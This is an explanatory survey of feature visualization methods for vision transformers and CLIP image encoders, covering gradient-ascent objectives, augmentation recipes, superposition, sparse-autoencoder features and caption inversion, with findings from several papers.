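# Feature visualization for vision transformers and large modern image models

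## How images are optimized to activate a unit, and how newer models differ from InceptionV1

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher uses an optimization procedure to change an image gradually until the image strongly activates that part, then looks at the result. The part, called a "unit", can be a single neuron, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image) or a logit (the score a classifier gives to one class before it converts its scores into probabilities). A "feature" is a unit, or a direction across many units, that researchers take to detect something in the image, such as fur or a curved edge.

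Feature visualization became well known through its use on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Image models have since become much larger, and many no longer use convolutions. The old procedure mostly produces images that people struggle to interpret when it is applied to these models.

An easier way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But if most pictures of dogs also show grass, the top photographs for a dog-ear unit will be full of grass, and a viewer cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to ears or grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization*, which set the standard method, that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. An image that starts as noise should acquire grass only if grass raises the activation.

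### One step of gradient ascent

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The task, in the form that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give it, is to

maximize f(x) − λR(x) over all images x,

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, x is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network's weights stay fixed throughout and only the image changes, which is the reverse of training.

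A step begins with a forward pass: the current image (random noise, at the start) goes through the network, and the researcher's program reads off f(x). Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, then yields the gradient, which tells for each of the 150,528 numbers how fast f would rise if that number went up a little. Leaving the penalty aside, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the update as

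x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

with η the learning rate. If η is 0.05, a pixel value with a gradient of 2 goes up by 0.1, and one with a gradient of −0.4 goes down by 0.02. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The usual name for the procedure is activation maximization. It finds a local maximum and not necessarily the highest one, so a different starting noise can lead to a different image.

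To visualize a class, f can be either the class's logit or its probability. Olah and colleagues got better images from logits. This may be because the optimizer can raise a class's probability by making all the other classes less likely, without adding much of the class itself to the image. They also suggested that probabilities may simply be harder to optimize.

### Why the plain version gives noise, and the 2017 recipe

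Optimizing an image without any penalty or constraint produces fine, meaningless texture that activates the unit very strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely noticeable changes that make a network misclassify them. Olah and colleagues traced part of the problem to the operations a convolutional network uses to reduce resolution by skipping or merging positions. These operations create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back through them. Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand the rest of the problem.

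Early methods removed noise by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step, but this also removed edges. The 2017 recipe relies on two other measures.

One method is to optimize an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to the finest grain. The optimizer adjusts the strengths of these waves, and fixed weights amplify the low frequencies before an inverse transform turns the waves back into pixels. A step of a given size therefore changes broad shapes more than grain. Red, green and blue values also rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training images and optimized in a colour space without it. Neither change affects which images are possible or where the maxima are, but both alter the direction of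 steepest ascent, and so probably which local maximum the optimizer reaches. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether these changes do more than speed up the optimization.

The other measure is to transform the image at random before each step. A pattern that works only when every pixel lines up exactly loses its effect once the picture shifts by a few pixels, while a dog's ear survives. With both measures in place the problem becomes

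maximize the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z))) over random transformations τ,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. At each step the original recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. It runs for 2,560 steps with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.05.

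Later papers use this recipe, called the "Fourier baseline" here, as the standard comparison, but their settings vary. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps, and Fel and colleagues used a set of ten transformations from Lucid, the code library released with the original article. Papers that report bad results for the baseline therefore did not all test exactly the same procedure.

A much stronger constraint is a learned prior, a generative model that has learned what real images look like and keeps the optimization close to them. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), the optimizer searches over the short list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture, so every candidate looks more or less like a photograph. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in stages, can serve the same purpose. But a learned prior can make the image less faithful, meaning that it reflects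 the network under study less and the generative model more. Bladon and Bent (2026) note in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that a face in the output may come from what the GAN has learned about faces. Much of the work since 2017 has tried to get readable images without losing faithfulness.

### What the recipe showed on InceptionV1

In InceptionV1, the images follow a clear progression from edges in the earliest layers to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects and whole objects. The method appealed to people mainly because it seemed to show a network building its representation of the world layer by layer.

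A single optimized image could still mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit in a middle layer (mixed4a, unit 143), it shows what looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them, and some of these had no eyes. The unit responds mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and grain. Another unit (mixed4e, unit 55) produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which no single description fits. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right parts of a network to examine.

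### How a vision transformer processes an image

Many newer image models are vision transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A common one is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels on a side. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 768 entries, the patch token. The model puts one extra vector in front, the CLS ("class") token, which corresponds to no part of the image. It then adds a learned position code to each of the 197 vectors.

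The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with two stages. In the attention stage, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. How closely one token's query matches another's key determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output, and any patch can draw information from any other. The feed-forward stage processes each token separately, widening its vector from 768 entries to 3,072, applying a nonlinearity and narrowing the result back to 768. Each stage adds its output to its input, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, a classifier uses only the CLS token.

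ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons (3,072 in each of 12 layers), and each takes a separate value at every token. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) visualizes a neuron by maximizing the sum of its values over all the patches, much as one would maximize a channel in InceptionV1.

Every layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so the design itself encodes which parts of the image are close together. In a ViT, only the feed-forward stages work locally. Attention spans the whole image from the first block on, and the model has to learn from its training data which patches are next to each other. ViTs are also large. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, ViT-L 307 million and ViT-H 632 million, compared with about 26 million for ResNet50V2, a widely used convolutional network.

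### CLIP, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Newer models also differ in how they are trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs (32,768 in the paper), training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. The image encoder can be a convolutional ResNet or a ViT. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify an image, a user writes a caption for each candidate class and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. A researcher who wants to visualize CLIP therefore has no ready-made class logit to maximize and has to choose an internal unit or a caption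 instead.

The leading explanation for units that respond to both cats and cars is superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was present only rarely, it kept all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but this interference causes little error when features are rare. A neuron in such a layer responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that features have a reason to line up with single neurons in the feed-forward layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each entry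 separately, but not in the residual stream.

If features are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for this. It takes an activation vector v, expands it into a much longer list φ(v) in which few entries are active, and rebuilds v from that list. In the simplest version, training minimizes

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁,

where v̂ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalizes activity in the list. Each entry of the list is a candidate feature, and since the gradient passes through the SAE as well, it can serve as f(x) like any neuron.

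*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a CLIP ViT-L, turning each activation vector into a list up to 64 times as long, with at most 20 entries active. It gives a neuron or SAE entry a higher score when the images that activate it are more similar. In layer 11, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE entry scored 0.61 when the list was no longer than the original vector, and 1.00 when it was longest. These scores don't show how typical entries compare. The original "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues would not expect clean features, so the gap between SAE entries and feed-forward neurons may well be smaller.

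### What the old recipe gives on newer models

The Fourier baseline still produces strong activations on these networks, but the images get worse, on convolutional networks as well as transformers. On a ViT and on ResNet50V2, Fel and colleagues found images with too much fine-grained content (they also measured the excess in the frequency spectrum), and adding more transformations did not help. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran the baseline on ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and ViT-L. The resulting images repeat the same hard-to-read motif across the frame instead of showing a recognizable object such as a dog or a candle.

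Görgün and colleagues measured this by optimizing images to raise the logit of an ImageNet class, then having classifiers label them. ViT-L/16 assigned only 25.3% of its own images to the intended class, and ResNet50 only 21.3%. CLIP, used as an independent classifier, labeled 1.7% of the ViT-L/16 images correctly, compared with 64.8% of real photographs. ConvNeXt, unusually, recognized 60.1% of its own images, but CLIP recognized only 2.8% of them.

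Many papers also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a network, summarizes each set's feature vectors by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zero means that the two summaries are identical. FID measures likeness to real images as a set, and it is a poor guide to whether anyone can read them. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues the baseline scored 1.63 on DenseNet121, another convolutional network, and 1,983 on ViT-L/32. Yet CLIP recognized the DenseNet121 images less often, 4.9% of the time against 10.3%.

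Some visualizations of transformers are still partly recognizable. In their ViT-B/16 images, Zhu and Cangelosi could make out diffuse red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", though without clear outlines. They knew which class each image represented, which makes such features easier to recognize. Bladon and Bent used a version of the recipe on a 40-layer video transformer joined to a model that predicts brain activity. They restricted the images to a coarse 64 by 64 grid of frequencies and to shades of grey, and those for the brain's face area contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines. Allowing colour hardly changed the predicted activation (0.343 against 0.339), but it added a pink and teal tint and fine texture to the face.

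## Vision transformers: which components give readable images

Görgün and colleagues measured poor results on ViTs when visualizing class logits. In the first large study of units inside ViTs, Ghiasi and colleagues found that the same procedure gave recognizable images for some parts of the network and noise for others.

### The objective and the augmentations

For entry i of the patch vectors at layer l, let fₚ(x) be its value at patch p when the network receives the image x. Ghiasi and colleagues add up these values over all patches and solve

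maximize Σₖ [ Σₚ fₚ(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ] over all images x.

Each aₖ is a random alteration of the image, and summing over k has the same effect as averaging over several altered copies. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and its weight λ is only 0.00005. (The published formula has a plus sign in front of the TV term. That would reward roughness in a maximization, but the text describes the term as a regularizer, so it has to be a penalty.)

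The optimization runs for 400 steps and uses eight altered copies of the image at each step. The program first shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, which is two patch widths in ViT-B/16. It then applies ColorShift, which multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and adds a random constant between −1 and 1. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to zero over the run. Ghiasi and colleagues call this last step "Gaussian smoothing". Averaging the activation over noisy copies makes it a smoother function of the image, but the image itself is not blurred.

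ColorShift comes from *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), an earlier paper by much of the same team. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues wanted one procedure that would produce images of ImageNet classes from a network of any design. The existing method DeepInversion steers the image towards statistics that many convolutional networks store in their batch normalization layers, which ViTs lack. Penalties such as TV work on any network, but their weights need tuning for each one.

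The team showed the tuning problem on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where a low TV weight gave a noisy image and a high one gave a blurred image. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered, and the method worked even without the TV penalty. The team conjectures that an image can get a high class score from natural-looking colours and textures without any meaningful content, and that constantly changing the colours prevents this.

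The full *Plug-In Inversion* recipe also grows the image from a small central patch through seven stages of increasing resolution, so that the object ends up whole and centered. To test it, the team made one image per class from ViT-B/32 and gave the images to a range of other classifiers. The classifiers chose the intended class 77.0% of the time on average, compared with 35.2% for images from DeepDream, an older method that relies on penalties. On ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention, the two methods performed about equally (49.2% and 51.3%). Classifiers can agree on cues that people don't see, so these percentages measure readability only indirectly. For the study of inner features, the team kept the shifts, ColorShift and the averaging over copies, and brought back a weak TV penalty.

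### Feed-forward neurons compared with keys, queries and values

Ghiasi and colleagues got their best images from neurons in the feed-forward stage, whose activations they measured just after the GELU nonlinearity. The image for one neuron in layer 5 looks like gravel. To check this interpretation, they searched the ImageNet validation set for the photograph that activates the neuron most, and found a lizard on a pebbly road. When they mapped the neuron's activation patch by patch, it was high on the gravel and low on the lizard.

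This pairing is more convincing than the optimized image alone. A viewer can see gravel in many grainy textures, but the photograph and the map come from ordinary forward passes, without optimization.

Keys, queries and values gave much worse results. High-frequency patterns dominated the images, which looked like adversarial examples. Images from early layers looked much like those from deep ones. The high-frequency patterns don't seem to reflect what a ViT normally relies on. When Ghiasi and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of test photographs, ViTs lost less accuracy than ResNets.

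The study produced feed-forward images for 38 models, including DeiT, Swin, Twins and other ViT variants, but the failures on keys, queries and values come from a standard ViT. It therefore gives good evidence that feed-forward neurons are usable targets in many transformers, but weaker evidence that the attention components are bad targets in all of them. The team also judged the images itself, without ratings from outside viewers.

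The feed-forward images change from layer to layer in much the same way as those from InceptionV1. Some neurons in ViTs trained with CLIP respond to broad themes such as music.

Optimized images from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether ViTs make more use of backgrounds. They masked the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured how often the correct class was among the model's top five guesses. On a normalized scale, ViT-B/16 scored 31.6% and ResNet-50 scored 18.7%. When they masked the background instead, ViT-B/16 scored 95.6% and ResNet-50 scored 89.7%. So ViTs make better use of backgrounds but also need them less, though the optimized images had suggested only the first of these findings.

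### Is the layer too crowded, or are its axes arbitrary?

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference between components to crowding, which amounts to superposition. Each key, query or value vector in ViT-B/16 represents many more concepts than its 768 entries, so an image that maximizes one entry mixes several concepts. The feed-forward stage has 3,072 entries, so individual neurons can represent fewer concepts.

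If crowding is the cause, the problem should get worse with depth, since deeper layers have more concepts to represent. The team's failed examples fit this prediction. Images for the inputs to the attention stages were roughly meaningful in early layers but hard to interpret in deeper ones.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve a shortage of space. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores only two features, fur and wheels. The network could still store them along the diagonals instead of the axes. The first entry would then be (fur + wheels)/√2, and an image that maximizes it would contain both fur and wheels.

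For keys and queries, the network has no particular reason to avoid this. Attention depends only on the dot product of a query q and a key k, and for any rotation R,

(Rq)·(Rk) = q·k.

A model with rotated keys and queries would therefore behave identically. The residual stream can also be rotated, because the weights on either side can absorb the rotation. In practice its axes do become somewhat special, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam, the optimizer commonly used in training, because Adam does not treat all rotations alike. The feed-forward stage cannot be rotated in this way, because rotating the entries before GELU would change the result. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected features to line up with single neurons there, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) takes the same view.

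Keys and feed-forward neurons differ in both width and nonlinearity, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. A direct test would keep the width at 3,072 and apply a random rotation to the feed-forward activations before visualizing single coordinates. If the images turned into noise, width alone could not explain why the originals were readable. One could also train several ViTs that differ only in the width of their feed-forward stage and have people rate the images without knowing which model produced them. If crowding makes images less readable, the narrower models should produce worse ones.

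One of the 38 models, DeiT-Tiny, already comes close to this second test. Its tokens have 192 entries, so its feed-forward stage has 768, the same width as the keys in ViT-B/16. Ghiasi and colleagues include its feed-forward images in their evidence that the method works. This somewhat weakens the idea that 768 entries are too few, but DeiT-Tiny is much smaller than ViT-B/16 and probably represents fewer concepts.

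SAEs provide more evidence, because they search for better directions within the same 768 dimensions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three base-size ViTs: a supervised classifier, CLIP and DINOv2 (a model trained on images without labels). It then compared SAE features with raw neurons in a blind test of 640 displays per layer. Raters scored each display as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). Both the researchers and 16 outside participants rated the SAE features higher at every layer.

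The displays showed real images and patches, so we can't tell from this result whether optimized images would improve too. The result does show that a 768-wide stream contains readable features along the right directions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar contrast in CLIP, where the top photographs for ordinary units mixed several things, while those for SAE features shared an attribute such as blond hair.

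Both explanations predict that SAEs will help, since an SAE can undo a rotation as well as superposition. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also reports a result that favours crowding. Except for the last two layers, deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary, or more active entries per token, for the SAE to reconstruct their activations equally well. Rotating the axes would not increase the number of features needed, so it seems likely that deep layers do hold more features. Arbitrary axes could still be the main reason single keys and queries look so bad.

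Either way, a feed-forward neuron is a better default target than a single coordinate of a key, a query or the residual stream.

### Choosing a token and a layer

Visualizing a ViT also requires choosing which tokens to include in the objective. Attention could make a feature's value at one patch reflect distant patches, though the gravel map suggests that this mixing is limited. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this by changing how ViT-B/16 uses its CLS token.

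The unmodified model classified 84.20% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The team then removed the CLS token from the first 11 blocks, so that patches could attend only to one another, and inserted a substitute before the last block. They had computed the substitute by running the CLS token through the network without any image, so it contained no information about the photographs. Accuracy fell only to 78.61%, so the last block alone can evidently collect most of what the classifier needs from the patches.

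They also applied the trained classifier to individual patch tokens after the last block, without any fine-tuning. A patch token gave the correct class 75.75% of the time on average, and the best patch position reached 80.16%. Since the classifier was trained only on the CLS token, the patch tokens must by then contain much the same information in much the same form. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block works like a learned version of average pooling, which many convolutional networks use to merge all positions at the end.

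For a feature in the last block, it should make little difference which token one maximizes. One neuron there, which responds to shopping carts, was active almost evenly across the whole photograph. In earlier blocks the patch tokens are the natural target, and maximizing a single patch is a different objective from maximizing the sum over patches. The sum increases whenever another patch starts to activate the feature, which favors images filled with copies of the same pattern. Some of the repetition in these images probably comes from maximizing the sum, so it is weak evidence about the network.

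The CLS token may still be useful before the last block. Removing it caused a drop of 5.6 percentage points, though some of that may be because the substitute was unlike any input the last block received in training. Evidence from a different model suggests that the token has features of its own. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and looked for features that are active at one position because of something at another. The few they found before layer 9 were all active only on the CLS token, so an objective that sums over patch tokens would miss them.

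Such displaced features became more common in deeper layers. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and found that the displaced share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. Tracing its activation back through the network showed that it depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture and on a frowning face. To check such tracings, they started with a blank image and put patches back in order of importance. The patches identified by tracing restored a feature's activation much better than the patches where the feature had been most active.

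In deep layers, a cropped patch or an activation map can therefore point to the wrong part of the picture. Optimization avoids this mistake because the gradient reaches every pixel that affects the feature, wherever the feature is active. For example, an optimized image for "despair" could in principle show the pills and the face. This is a reason to keep trying to make optimized images work on ViTs, even though real photographs are easier to obtain.

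### Hidden dimensions in the early layers

Zhu and Cangelosi chose a different target for the inner layers of ViT-B/16. They took one of the 768 dimensions of a layer's hidden state, combined its values over all tokens (including CLS), and maximized the result with their version of the Fourier baseline. They treated a hidden dimension as the counterpart of a convolutional channel. This analogy is weak because a channel usually passes through its own nonlinearity, while a dimension of the residual stream does not.

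Zhu and Cangelosi's images cover layers 1 to 5. Layers 1 and 2 show fine, regular textures of dots, lines and stripes, layers 3 and 4 show more structured patterns, and layer 5 shows complex patterns that extend over the whole frame. Zhu and Cangelosi take this as a sign that ViTs form global representations earlier than convolutional networks do. But the images would also become more complex if the hidden dimensions were already mixing several features by layer 5. The images alone don't show which explanation is right, and the paper includes no ratings or other measurements that could.

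The partial success in early layers agrees with what Ghiasi and colleagues saw at the inputs to the attention stages, which they also read from the narrow stream. Zhu and Cangelosi add that optimization gets harder as ViTs grow because the gradients become less informative, but they did not test this by varying the size of the ViT. They suggest learned priors or diffusion models as a remedy.

Some of the noise may come from dividing the image into patches. In the same paper, Zhu and Cangelosi used gradient ascent to make small changes to photographs so that a network would misclassify them. On ViT-B/16 the changes formed a visible grid or checkerboard, which was absent or much weaker on ResNet50V2. Zhu and Cangelosi suspect that the division into patches causes this pattern. If so, the first operation in a ViT leaves a regular pattern in the gradient, much as the resolution-reducing operations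 do in a convolutional network.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as targets

If single coordinates are the problem, the obvious step is to maximize an SAE feature instead. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on transformers. They trained one shared dictionary of 6,144 entries on the final layers of three ViTs: DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does. At each training step, one randomly chosen model i supplies its activations, and its encoder turns them into a sparse list Z. Three decoders then rebuild the activations of all three models from that list, and training minimizes

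Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖,

where A⁽ʲ⁾ holds the activations of model j and D⁽ʲ⁾ is its decoder. Entry k should then stand for roughly the same thing in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues optimized a separate image for each model to maximize the same entry, using MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues that fixes the strengths of an image's frequencies.

The images are recognizable and include curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. Simple patterns are larger in the images from DINOv2 than in those from the other two models, a difference that would be hard to discover from a collection of photographs.

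One entry was active on brown grass in real photographs, but some of its optimized images also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that animals also influence the entry. They may be right, and an activation map could easily fail to show such an influence. But the birds could also be a by-product of the optimization. Comparing the entry's activation on photographs of grass with and without birds would be a simple test.

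This is the best evidence so far that SAE features make good targets in ViTs, but the paper shows only selected examples. It also doesn't use the same optimizer to make comparison images for raw coordinates, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the SAE and how much from MACO.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combined SAEs with activation maximization too, on a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 that had both been fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. The objective is

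maximize φₗ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂ TV(x),

where φₗ is the activation of SAE feature l and the penalties discourage extreme pixel values and roughness. Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale are part of the procedure as well. In the published example, noise turns first into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

That example comes from the ResNet-18. For the ViT, Flovik provides heat maps on real photographs, which mark the church and the dog that the features respond to. SALVE also gives evidence that the ViT features affect the model's decisions, since editing the classifier's weights to suppress the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. Neither result shows whether an optimized image of a ViT feature would be readable. The SAE takes the CLS token after the last block as input,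 and a single feature there largely accounts for each class, so maximizing a feature might well have the same problem as maximizing a class logit.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* considered optimized images for its SAE features but rejected them, citing earlier studies in which such images were less helpful than real ones and harder to interpret on ViTs. Whole photographs also worked poorly in early layers. An early feature is often active on only a few patches, sometimes just one, and a viewer who sees the entire picture cannot tell which detail matters. The paper therefore showed raters the patches with the highest activation, together with the photographs and class labels. Early features that had seemed impossible to interpret were then consistently interpretable.

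They used this display to annotate about 6,600 features across the three models. In an early layer of the supervised ViT, they found curve detectors, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering all angles, as in InceptionV1. They confirmed the tuning with synthetic images of curves.

Some other early features would be hard to capture with any of the optimization recipes above. One first-layer detector responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid, and not when it is split across several patches. Random shifts during optimization vary this alignment, so the resulting image would not show that it matters. Other early features respond to a particular row or column of the input image regardless of its content, so there is no visual pattern for an optimizer to produce.

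## CLIP image encoders with ResNet and transformer backbones

CLIP learns from captions, which mention people, places, moods and brands as well as objects, so its image encoder may contain features that a classifier lacks. Researchers can look for these features by optimizing an image to maximize a single neuron's activation or to make the encoder's final output match a caption's vector.

### Neurons for a concept in the ResNet version

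In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) mainly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They found neurons in its last convolutional layer that respond to one concept in several forms. For example, neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

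The team judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that the team could tell apart, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. They surveyed this layer using optimized images, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and English words rendered as images, so the 76% does not measure how well optimized images work alone.

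A ReLU nonlinearity follows each residual connection in this ResNet, so its neurons, like the feed-forward neurons of a ViT, are not arbitrary axes. Goh and colleagues also had the impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. But they had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why. They describe CLIP's image side as a ResNet, so the ViT design can't be the only reason large models are hard to visualize.

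Some concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP could often recognize personal photos taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected the information was stored as a direction or in some more complicated form.

### Steering the image towards a face or a word

When a neuron responds to faces, drawings and writing, a single optimized image tends to show only one of these or mix them into something unreadable. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the optimization towards a chosen theme, which they call a facet, such as faces, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes or nature.

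For the face facet, they collected pictures of faces and trained a linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the activations of an earlier layer. Call those activations g(x), the classifier's weights w, and the rest of the network up to the neuron f. The objective is then to

maximize f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

The first term is the neuron's activation. The second term multiplies each entry of g(x) by its gradient, which roughly estimates how much that entry contributes to the neuron. The weights in w favour the entries associated with faces. Suppose an entry has the value 3 and a face weight of 2. If the entry doesn't affect the neuron, its gradient is zero and it adds nothing to the objective. With the simpler term wᵀg(x), it would add 6, and the optimizer could draw a face unrelated to the neuron. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler term and got much worse images.

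Visualizations made with the face facet show smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock for different emotion neurons. The objective rewards faces, so the presence of a face is no evidence about the neuron. The expression is more informative because the facet's weights are the same for every neuron.

The researchers learned new facts from some of the optimized images. The image for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama. They can't have read this into the image, and no learned prior could have supplied it, so it must have come from CLIP.

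### Checking the neurons with photographs

Even a faithful optimized image shows only what activates a neuron most. To study weaker responses, Goh and colleagues divided a neuron's activation range into equal intervals, sampled photographs from each, and had someone label them without seeing the activations. For a Donald Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

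One CLIP neuron responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium activations, which are much more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. An image optimized to maximize the neuron's activation would probably show the flags and names and miss the response to ethnicity, which matters most for questions of bias.

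The team also tested whether the neurons' response to writing affects CLIP's classifications. A neuron for waste containers responded to words such as "trash" and "garbage", so they wrote "trash" eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This changed about 7.6% of the pixels, and CLIP labelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. In the same test with dollar signs, CLIP labelled 36.4% of the photographs as piggy banks. These results are stronger evidence that text in an image affects CLIP's classifications than any optimized image containing letters.

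### Abstract features in the ViT version

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their ViT method to feed-forward neurons in CLIP and found features they did not see in ViTs trained only as classifiers. They show each optimized image beside some of the ImageNet photographs that activate the feature most.

| Optimized image | Photographs beside it | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons | Morbidity |
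| A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer | Music |
| Sharp boundaries | Distinct pictures placed side by side | "Before and after" or "step-by-step" |
| A scene from a high viewpoint | Scenes from a high viewpoint | The preposition "from above" |
| A crowd of people | Many copies of one kind of object | Adjectives for a multitude |

"From above" is the only label that the optimized image is enough to support. Skulls and tombstones suggest death, but a viewer could just as well call the feature "graveyard", and the photographs of weapons and zombies make the broader label plausible. Nobody would infer music in general from a disco ball without the photographs. The optimized image of a crowd is misleading by itself, because the photographs show that the feature responds more to repetition than to people.

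The link to parts of speech is weaker still. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the feature for sharp boundaries helps CLIP match captions such as "before and after". The pictures are equally consistent with a detector for straight borders between unlike regions, which a network could use for many purposes. Researchers could test the suggestion by changing the neuron's activation and measuring which captions then match the image better or worse.

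There is also less evidence for the morbidity and music features than for the ResNet neurons. For each of these two features, Ghiasi and colleagues show seven of the ten top photographs, all from the upper end of the neuron's range. We can't tell from these photographs whether the neuron would respond to the written word "death" or "music", as neuron 244 does to "spider". Caption training seems likely to produce abstract features in both kinds of backbone, but nobody has compared the two with the same optimizer and checks.

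*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2025) describes neurons in words, without making an image, by following each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to the output. The description covers what a neuron does to CLIP's output, while an optimized image shows what activates it. Each neuron's effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images.

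### Optimizing an image to match a caption

Inverting CLIP means searching for an image whose vector points the same way as the vector of a given caption. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from noise and

maximize cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β‖x‖₁,

where V is the image encoder, T the text encoder, p the caption and A a random alteration. The last two terms penalize roughness and large pixel values. The alterations include rotation, shifting, rescaling, changes of colour and added noise. The image begins at 64 by 64 pixels and grows to 128 and then 224 over 3,400 steps, so the broad layout forms before the detail.

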